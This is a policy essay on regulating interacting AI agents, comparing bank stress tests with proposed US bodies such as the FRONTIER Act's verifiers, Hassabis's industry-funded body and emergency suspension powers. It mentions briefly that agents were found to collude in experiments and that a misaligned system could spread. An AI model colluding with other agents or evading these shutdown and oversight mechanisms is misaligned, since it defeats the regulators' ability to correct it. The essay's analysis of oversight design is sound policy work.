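In a typical bank stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession, and the test estimates each bank's losses and remaining capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses before depositors lose money. In 2009, US supervisors tested the 19 largest banking groups and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Economists widely credit the exercise with helping to restore confidence, although it also helped that the government promised to provide any capital investors would not.

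European supervisors stress-tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Stress tests can also model the wrong crisis. Rising interest rates helped destroy Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, but the previous year's main US stress scenario had assumed falling rates. The bank wasn't among those tested, but passing would have been little evidence that it could withstand rising rates.

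These tests mostly examined banks one at a time. In an exercise that ended in November 2024, the Bank of England tried to capture how firms affect each other. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors described what they would do in a sudden market shock. The Bank combined their answers and described the resulting market to the firms, which then revised their plans. Some investors had counted on lending that the banks said they would not provide, a mismatch that a survey of any one firm would not have revealed.

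In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. It criticised the authorities for waiting to see how the risks developed, and it urged the government to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers.

An AI stress test could follow the Bank of England's two-round format. In the first round, firms would report how their payment agents respond to a short delay. The supervisor would add up the extra payments and holds, then ask firms how their agents would respond to the longer delay that these would cause. The supervisor could run copies of the actual agents together, whereas a bank can only predict how its managers would behave in a crisis. The test would still depend on choosing a realistic scenario, and it would miss any agent whose owner did not take part.

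### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

*Macroprudential regulation* aims to keep the whole financial system stable, not only each firm. Mehta's proposal applies this approach to the AI systems that leading labs use internally. The proposal has two layers and borrows from Basel III, the international rules for banks agreed after the 2008 financial crisis.

The first layer is a reporting system. Labs, researchers and government testers would send warnings to a public coordinator, which would pass them to specialist groups with plans already in place. The coordinator would also look for connections between labs, such as the same method of defeating safeguards working at two labs within a short period, and raise an alarm when it found one. This is the most promising part of the proposal for network risks, because neither lab could see the pattern alone.

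The second layer would set stronger precautions for riskier systems. Mehta estimates the possible reach of a failure as

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for "Effective Compute-at-Risk". C is the computing used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R each range from 0 to 1. A second measure counts hours of expert testing, with more weight for testers who are independent and have fuller access to the model. A third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results would lead to more audits, tighter limits on the model's access to tools or slower deployment.

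ECAR multiplies a model's autonomy and reach scores by its training compute, which could give a misleading picture of network risk. Suppose a frontier model used 10^26 calculations in training and scores 0.5 for both autonomy and reach, giving it an ECAR of 2.5 × 10^25. A small model trained with 10^24 calculations that scores the maximum of 1 for both has an ECAR of 10^24. The small model has twice the reach, but its ECAR is 25 times lower. This would become a problem if regulators extended the measure to commercial products, which Mehta sees as a natural second phase.

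The comparison with banks fails most clearly on capital. A bank with $10 billion of capital that loses $4 billion on bad loans still has $6 billion, and its depositors are safe. An AI agent has no balance sheet, and although more testing may make a failure less likely, it provides no money to cover the damage. Auditors can also check a bank's capital against its accounts, but no comparable accounts exist for a model's capabilities.

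Mehta acknowledges this and adds three other differences. No market continuously prices the risk that an AI lab poses, capabilities change much faster than the credit cycle, and no central bank can stop a misaligned system from spreading by supplying emergency money. Banks have also manipulated their own risk estimates, and labs would have similar reasons to do the same. Mehta concedes that the measures could give false assurance and wants to test them in pilot exercises first. Until those take place, regulators have better reason to adopt the reporting system than the scores.

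### Could uniform rules make systems fail together?

The economist Jon Danielsson has long argued that uniform financial rules can cause the crises they are supposed to prevent. If all banks measure risk in the same way, they all see the same assets become riskier at once. Each bank can make itself safer by selling those assets, but when all the banks sell, prices fall, the assets look riskier still and the rules encourage more selling. In 2001, Danielsson and colleagues raised this objection to the draft of Basel II, the international bank rules that preceded Basel III. Danielsson has since warned that financial firms relying on similar AI systems could also act alike.

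A rule for agents could easily have this flaw. The prescriptive rule described earlier would make every payment agent wait 30 minutes before resending a delayed payment. If a fault held up 90,000 payments in one minute, the agents would resend them all together half an hour later, which might cause a second failure. Requiring a random wait of 15 to 45 minutes would spread them out at about 3,000 a minute. Engineers already use random delays to stop computers from overwhelming a network when they reconnect.

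The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think society should prepare to withstand and recover from failures, because nobody can predict them all. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, partly because these leave many products dependent on the same models. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread among Windows computers because one flaw exposed a huge number of machines. Licensing could create a similar dependence if only a few companies could afford to comply.

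Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against the other duties. Common formats for identifiers and incident reports make it easier to compare agents without making the agents behave alike. They favour better monitoring of AI failures, and limits on dependence serve their aim of avoiding a monoculture. The law may also need to require some resilience, because a company that adds a backup pays the whole cost but shares the benefit.

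If developers all train their agents to pass the same standard tests, the agents may end up with the same blind spots. A regulator could reduce this risk by changing the scenarios each year, keeping some secret and accepting different ways of passing. That would make results harder to compare between years, and companies would reasonably complain that they could not know in advance exactly what they had to achieve.

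## Should there be a dedicated regulator, and what kind?

Someone has to collect the near-miss reports and organise the system-wide stress tests. Legislators could give this work to a dedicated regulator, leave it with existing regulators, or set up a central body to support them. The American debate of 2026 has mostly been about a different job, checking powerful models one developer at a time.

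### The case for a new body

Few people can test advanced AI well, and many of them work for the companies that a regulator would oversee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that such people will be the scarcest resource for any oversight body. If a government hired 60 of them and divided them among 12 sector regulators, each regulator would get five, and all 12 teams might end up examining the same few models. A single body could examine each model once, in more depth, and share the results.

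A new body could also have authority over companies in different industries. After the payment failure, it could demand logs from the lab, the payment processor and the bank, and work out the order in which their agents responded to each other.

Pooling incident reports also helps across sectors. Suppose a flaw in a popular model causes four incidents at banks, three at hospitals, three at power companies and two at airlines in one year. Each sector's regulator could reasonably treat its few cases as unrelated accidents, but a single recipient would have twelve similar reports. In the United States, no agency clearly has the job of collecting them. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to work out why AI systems malfunction when they do.

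The idea of an AI agency is more than a decade old. In 2014, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, mainly to advise other parts of government. Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that an agency certify AI systems as safe and that the makers of certified systems face less liability. In 2017, Andrew Tutt called for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration to approve certain algorithms before sale. The idea reached a much wider audience in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models.

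### The case for existing regulators

A regulator that knows an industry can judge which failures matter. A bank supervisor understands that delaying wages by a day does more harm than delaying most invoices, and a health regulator knows which equipment hospitals cannot do without. AI specialists at a new agency would have to learn this or ask someone who knows.

Existing regulators also have inspectors and legal powers today, whereas a new agency could take years to begin enforcing rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, soon after a financial crisis had made it a priority. The bureau opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. An AI agency that took as long would begin enforcing its first major rules three and a half years after its founding statute, when AI agents might work quite differently.

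Regulators with overlapping powers can give contradictory orders. During the payment failure, an AI agency might want to suspend the lab's payment agent at once, while a financial supervisor might want it to keep running until businesses had another way to pay their staff. A statute can specify whose order prevails, but the officials would still lose time consulting each other.

A single regulator can also become a shared point of failure. If it misses a flaw in a model, banks, hospitals and power companies may all rely on its mistaken approval. Regulators that use different methods are less likely to miss the same flaw, although they will disagree more often about models that are safe.

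The US government has so far relied heavily on the Treasury. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) describes a June executive order that directed the department to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, within 30 days. Gold Eagle coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and companies take part voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that his department's mandate is the financial sector, but that it tries to share what it learns with other sectors through Gold Eagle (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

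This is useful against hostile instructions that exploit a known software flaw, but it would do little about three agents that work properly and still create a backlog. Senator Mark Warner has asked the Treasury to develop rules for AI agents in finance. Those rules could cover the bank's agent and perhaps the fraud agent, but they would not cover the hospital group's purchasing agent.

Congress could also give an existing department new powers. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging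 Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

### A central body that supports sector regulators

Under the middle option, a central body would collect incident reports, test widely used models and keep a record of which industries depend on them. Sector regulators would still write the rules and issue orders for their own industries. Ten regulators sharing information directly would need 45 separate arrangements to cover every pair, but only ten if each shared it through the central body.

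The National Transportation Safety Board does part of this job for American transport. It investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so its investigators can say when the FAA's rules contributed to a crash. A similar board for AI could have given every regulator involved in the payment failure the same account of what happened.

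A central body that can only make recommendations may not be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models but cannot order companies to change them. Sector regulators can act on their findings only against the companies they regulate, which usually do not include the AI developer. The central body would therefore need some authority of its own over developers, at least the power to demand information.

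When regulators coordinate through a council, its work depends heavily on the members it has at the time, as American finance shows. In 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators. The council can place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. It used this power on four companies, but by the end of 2018 none of them remained under that supervision. The insurer MetLife won in court, and the council released the other three. At least one had shrunk a great deal, so this was not simply neglect.

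For network risks, adding a central body alongside existing regulators looks better than relying on those regulators alone or replacing them with a new one. Their main weakness is that their information is scattered, and a central body would address that while keeping their knowledge of fields such as hospitals and payments. An entirely new regulator makes more sense for the companies and places that no sector regulator covers, such as AI developers and the open web.

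### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put federal oversight in the Commerce Department, under a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the minimum requirements for safety plans. Independent verification organisations would do most of the checking. These are private bodies that the government licenses to assess whether a developer manages its risks adequately.

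An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would also submit its proposed tests, its method for deciding what a developer must correct, and a plan for keeping up with new models. Only developers in the bill's top tier for revenue and spending would have to hire one of these verifiers. The U.S. House of Representatives text then sets out a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
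2. Within 14 days, the developer explains how it will correct any weaknesses.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion.

The verifier cannot block a model itself. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model with an emergency order. The assessment continues after release and also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

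The verifier would have a strong reason to report problems. It could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to act on its advice. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

Supporters like the bill's division of labour. The newsletter Policy Gradients argues that the bill uses the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, says that people now at Fathom developed the model a decade ago. The model has since inspired bills, studies and pilots in several states.

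Critics worry about a shortage of verifiers. The commentator amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, imagines three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for each appointment, and argues that such a shortage would work like a ban. The bill guards against an initial shortage by delaying the duty to hire a verifier until at least a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for a client. But if Commerce never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. Even if Commerce met its 180-day deadline for the rules and issued the first licence six months later, developers could wait until two years after the bill became law to hire a verifier.

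The office itself may be weak, as the title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* suggests. The bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no budget for it, and the bill's registration fees would pay only for running the register. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft had instead given the licensing job to CAISI, which already existed. According to ArcaMax, that draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, on top of licensing fees.

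Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants government officials to review the most advanced models themselves. He has said that private audits alone are not enough. Direct review would avoid having developers pay their own assessors, but the government would have to compete with verifiers and AI labs for specialists.

Neither arrangement would have done much about the payment failure. A verifier could ask the lab how its payment agent responds to delays, but the bill gives the verifier no right to see the bank's or the processor's records. The Under Secretary would receive reports about several large developers and could compare the reports, but the bill doesn't require this. The reports would also concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, which exclude late wages.

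Trahan outlined changes on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the changes would create an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department, let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and preserve state laws that are stronger than the federal law. The power to order corrections would address a complaint from Fathom, which wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

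### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed compulsory registration for agents, would give private regulators a larger role. *Regulatory Markets*, her 2023 paper with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve those outcomes.

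A FRONTIER Act verifier assesses a developer against a public standard, under minimum requirements that officials write. In a regulatory market, the private regulator would also write the detailed rules. This could help where officials lack technical knowledge, because they would only need to define an acceptable result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, which works best when failures are common enough to count. Suppose a strict regulator's clients each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a lenient regulator's clients each have a 1-in-200 chance. If each regulator has ten clients and the risks are independent, the strict one has a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster. The lenient one has a 61% chance,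 even though its clients are five times as likely to cause one. The government could therefore learn very little from a clean record about which regulator was better.

If the wholesaler and the hospital group used different private regulators, neither would be responsible for the message that connected the two organisations. A government could set a goal for the market as a whole, such as a limit on how far a planted false message may spread. But if the market missed it, the government would have to decide whose licence to withdraw. Competing regulators would also have a commercial reason to keep incident data to themselves, so the government would probably need to make them share it.

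Competition among private regulators offers one protection against correlated failure. If they use different tests, developers are less likely to train all their agents to pass the same one. No government has yet tried such a market for AI. The closest proposal before Congress is the FRONTIER Act's use of verifiers.

### An aviation agency for AI

The heads of three leading AI companies have each proposed a different institution. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they disagree mainly about whether the government alone should have the final say.

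Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a dedicated federal agency modelled on the FAA that could, from the day it opens, block the release of an AI model. Only Congress could create such an agency, and it has neither done so nor passed Anthropic's own draft bill.

A regulator with the power to block releases would judge one model at a time, so it would probably approve the lab's payment agent, which was dangerous only in combination with the other two agents.

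For this problem, the FAA's work to prevent collisions is a better model than its certification of aircraft designs, which Amodei's proposal emphasises. The FAA runs air traffic control, which keeps planes from different airlines apart. Airliners must also carry collision-avoidance equipment that directs one crew to climb and the other to descend if two planes come too close. An AI agency that only approved models would have no comparable way to manage how those models interact.

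### An industry-funded body under federal supervision

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs and funds to make and enforce rules under a government agency's supervision. His model in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

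Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a proposed body funded mostly by the AI labs and overseen by a board with a majority of independent members. The body's experts would write the tests, including the ones that decide which models count as "frontier". At first, developers would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, and no one could block a release. If the tests worked, they could become compulsory, and a model that failed could not go on sale in the United States.

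This design tests models only before release. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a certificate from a single date becomes unreliable when the system changes between measurements. In a network, an update to another company's agent can also make the certificate unreliable.

After the flash crash of May 2010, US securities regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of it. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, that follows each order from one market to the next. The missing equivalent for AI would be a common record of interactions between agents, at least in areas such as payments, and testing a model for 30 days would not produce one.

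However, Hassabis's body would have a rare chance to run unreleased models from several competing labs against each other before the public used any of them. These tests would cover some of the collusion and shared errors that researchers have found in experiments, but they would miss the small models behind the fraud agent and the bank's agent. Holding every leading lab's next model in one place would also make the body a target for foreign spies.

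The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends separating three jobs from the start: writing the safety specifications, building the testing equipment and evaluating the models. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for the specifications, while the labs could fund shared equipment. This would reduce the labs' influence over what counts as safe and let officials add a specification for interactions without asking the labs to finance it.

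The administration considered a similar plan in July. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Nobody had settled what the regulator would test, how it would be paid for or what the SEC would do in practice.

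The legal reason for choosing the SEC is that, according to Fortune (2026), it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But its expertise is in securities markets, and Congress would probably have to extend its authority before a self-regulatory organisation could keep an AI model off the market.

By early December, there was no public sign that either version had opened, although Hassabis had hoped for a working body before the end of the year. The September accord at the White House relied instead on each company's own controls and auditors. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*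 (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

### An international forum

Altman wants an international forum, led by the US, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Any country or company that refused to comply could lose access to advanced models and to members' markets. Altman compares the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

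An international body has a clear advantage when agents trade across borders. If the wholesaler were in Germany and the hospital group in Canada, neither country's regulator could easily obtain both companies' records. Such a body could agree on common log formats and a way to share the logs.

Altman's plan, as Axios describes it, centres on certification, but certifying both countries' companies would not reveal how their agents affect each other. The comparison with nuclear inspection also has limits. IAEA inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but a company can copy an AI agent in seconds and change its connections without moving anything physical. The IAEA also depends on governments to enforce its findings.

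Other governments may not accept American leadership. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are likely to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body set international standards. Altman's forum would face some of the same resistance, even with public funding. It is still a proposal and would need agreement among governments as well as a decision in Washington.

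### A federal department or a federal charter

A bill from the left of the Democratic caucus would give the government much more control over AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

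A department would be the most complete form of dedicated regulator, with a seat in the cabinet and potentially authority over every industry. But the main prohibitions in the bill, which has not become law, depend on how capable a system is. The bank's small model would fall far below any definition of superintelligence, and so would most of the purchasing agents that could together cause a shortage. Congress could give the department a separate duty to monitor such agents.

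Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes federal charters, which AI companies would have to renew every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need approval from Congress. Government facilities would test high-risk systems before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. A company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both.

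Separating infrastructure from AI systems might prevent one company's collapse from disrupting both. It would not stop a hundred AI companies from renting the same data centres, so a regulator would still need to track who depended on whom. In late November, Jayapal's plan was a framework, not yet a bill.

### Powers over interactions

| Design | Who sets standards and tests | Who can say no | Powers over interactions among several developers' systems | Status in early December 2026 |
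|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce official sets minimum requirements; licensed private verifiers assess | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | None specific; officials could compare reports | Trahan is revising it; no House vote |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Federal agency | The agency, before release | None specific; main power applies to single models | Proposal |
| Hassabis's body | Industry-funded body with a mostly independent board | Nobody at first; later the body | Only tests models before release, but could test them together | Proposal |
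| Treasury version | New regulator reporting to the SEC | Undecided | Undecided | Under review in July; no public sign of adoption |
| Altman's forum | US-led international forum | Members, by withholding models or market access | None specific; certifies countries and companies | Proposal |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The law itself bans superintelligence | None specific; main bans depend on capability | Introduced in September |
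| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; licensed private regulators write rules and test | Private regulators, under government supervision | Only if the government sets a goal for the whole market | Academic proposal |

None of these designs was written mainly for network risks, and the missing powers would be easier to add to some than to others. The FRONTIER Act already creates an official who receives reports from several developers. Congress could let that official order two verifiers to run a joint test, and require companies outside the top tier to supply records after an incident. Amodei's proposed agency could copy the FAA's work on traffic as well as certification. A ban on superintelligence is harder to adapt because it depends on capability.

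A new Congress will decide which of these ideas survive. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on 4 December about what a final bill should contain. Disputes over committee jurisdiction may slow the choice of an institution. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft that gave rise to the FRONTIER Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

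The president can also veto a bill. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If all of them supported a new regulator, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

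## What powers and independence could the regulator have?

Any regulator Congress created would need several legal powers to deal with something like the payment failure, and American law limits each of them in a different way.

| Power | Use in the payment failure | Main legal check in the US | What the FRONTIER Act provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Compare logs from all three companies | Demands must be relevant and not too vague | Developers' reports and verifiers' files |
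| Inspect | Examine an agent and its records on site | A warrant, if the company refuses entry | Access for verifiers and auditors, not officials |
| Make rules | Require a random wait before an agent resends a payment | Public comment and court review | Rules on safety plans and verifiers |
| Penalise | Fine a company that hides its logs | A jury trial for many money penalties | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |
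| Suspend | Stop agents from resending payments | Notice, a hearing and court review | Emergency orders against frontier models |

Inspection may be the hardest of these powers to secure. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. Courts make an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms and alcohol, but AI has no such history.

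Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security could read a verifier's full report and supporting files, and could order an extra assessment after an incident. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) criticises the bill for giving officials no subpoena or other investigative powers, which slightly understates what the bill provides. But the Under Secretary's powers apply only to the top tier of developers, which the Institute puts at roughly five companies, so the bank and the processor could refuse to answer.

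### Emergency suspension under the FRONTIER Act

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, the model's release, or its use inside the company. The Secretary would need a written finding, with facts and reasons, that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule any objection.

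The process starts with a provisional order, for which a preliminary determination is enough. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing. Suppose Commerce served a provisional order on 1 March and both sides used all the time available:

1. By 11 March, the developer applies for an expedited hearing.
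2. By 10 April, the Secretary holds the hearing and rules on it. Commerce has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. On 10 April, the Secretary can issue a final order, which lasts up to 90 days, until 9 July. Without a final order, the provisional one lapses on 15 April, after 45 days.
4. Before 9 July, the Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 more days, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

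No court could review the provisional order until the final order was issued, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. In this example, the developer would wait 40 days before a judge could consider whether Commerce had a good case. Once the developer sued, the federal district court in Washington, DC, would have ten days to set a schedule. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court paused it. The judge could overturn it only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge asks whether the Secretary's reasoning was sound, and may uphold a decision that the judge would not have made.

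A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Anyone who defied it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a higher maximum penalty of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could suspend a model only by applying to the district court in Washington, which could order the suspension for an initial 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a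 suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. The draft partly addresses this because Commerce would already have to show an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. But in a close case, a list of only the harms from acting could sway the court against acting.

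Anthropic has reason to fear officials who can act alone. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, MeriTalk reports. Commerce used export-control law to do this, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says access returned the next day. The Center for American Progress argues that the order and other steps the administration took in 2026 amount to a licensing regime that Congress never passed.

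Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he accepts that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit the shutdown power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). The FRONTIER Act would instead address this worry by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as foreign espionage, could probably still use export controls.

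Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, compares the company's draft bill with workplace safety law, under which officials ask a judge to stop an imminent danger. He concedes that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a frontier model could do irreversible harm, so officials should be able to stop it first and argue afterwards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft. However, Cimino's firmest promise concerns the parts that override state law.

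### Which procedure is fast enough for a cascade?

Neither procedure could have stopped the payment failure in time. The backlog grew by a fifth every ten minutes, so it would have tripled in an hour. Commerce would have needed more than an hour to find out which agents were involved. Only an automatic pause that operators had set up beforehand could have worked fast enough.

Emergency orders are more useful against harm that builds up over days or weeks, such as purchasing agents hoarding medical supplies. Even then, a lack of information may delay an order more than a judge would. A FRONTIER Act order has to name the developer and the model, and for the first nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, the Secretary would not have known whom to name.

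Both bills are also designed for problems caused by one developer's model. In the payment failure, the Secretary could not have issued orders to the bank or the processor, because neither was a frontier developer. However, one part of the FRONTIER Act would adapt well to networks. An order can be limited to particular uses of a model, so it could stop an agent from resending payments without stopping its other work.

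Financial law has a precedent for emergency orders that do not require a finding of fault. In September 2008, the SEC banned short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in the shares of 799 financial companies for about three weeks. The ban applied across the market, and the SEC did not have to find that any particular trader had caused the crisis. Later research mostly found that the ban made the shares harder to trade and did little to support their prices, so a regulator can also use such a power badly.

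A statute on network risks could combine the two approaches. For example, it could let the regulator suspend one function, such as automatic resending, in every agent on a payment system for 72 hours, and require a judge to approve any extension. Early court review matters more here than for an order against a single developer, because most of the companies the order binds will have done nothing wrong.

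### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

In the United States, the president can now dismiss almost anyone who might hold these powers. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, had let Congress allow the removal of some agency heads only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled it six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held that the commission exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its members at will.

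The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook*, it decided 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could keep her post while she challenged her removal. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court relied on history, because the First and Second Banks of the United States operated independently of presidents and the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. An AI regulator has no comparable predecessor, so Congress probably could not protect its head from removal by copying the Federal Reserve's rules.

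Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court left some questions open, including whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants, and the position of judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.

The ruling weakens some proposals for an AI regulator more than others. The self-regulatory organisation that Demis Hassabis favours would probably answer to the SEC, and a president could now replace the SEC's commissioners. The ruling does little to weaken the FRONTIER Act, because the president can already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, and the Under Secretary would have neither a fixed term nor Senate confirmation.

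### Limits on rules, fines and private regulators

Three other lines of cases affect how a regulator could use its powers. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright*. Shortly before that decision, the Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) illustrated the change with a law on "small electric motors". The Department of Energy had applied the law to motors of up to three horsepower, and a court accepted this as reasonable. Without deference, the court would have asked whether the department's reading was the best one.

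This matters for networks because most AI bills refer to single models. A regulator could not easily stretch "a single incident involving a frontier model" to cover thousands of purchasing agents that run on small models. The institute suggests that Congress state explicitly which choices it leaves to the agency. A statute could, for instance, let the regulator decide which groups of interacting systems pose a serious risk. A court would then review only whether the regulator had stayed within that discretion.

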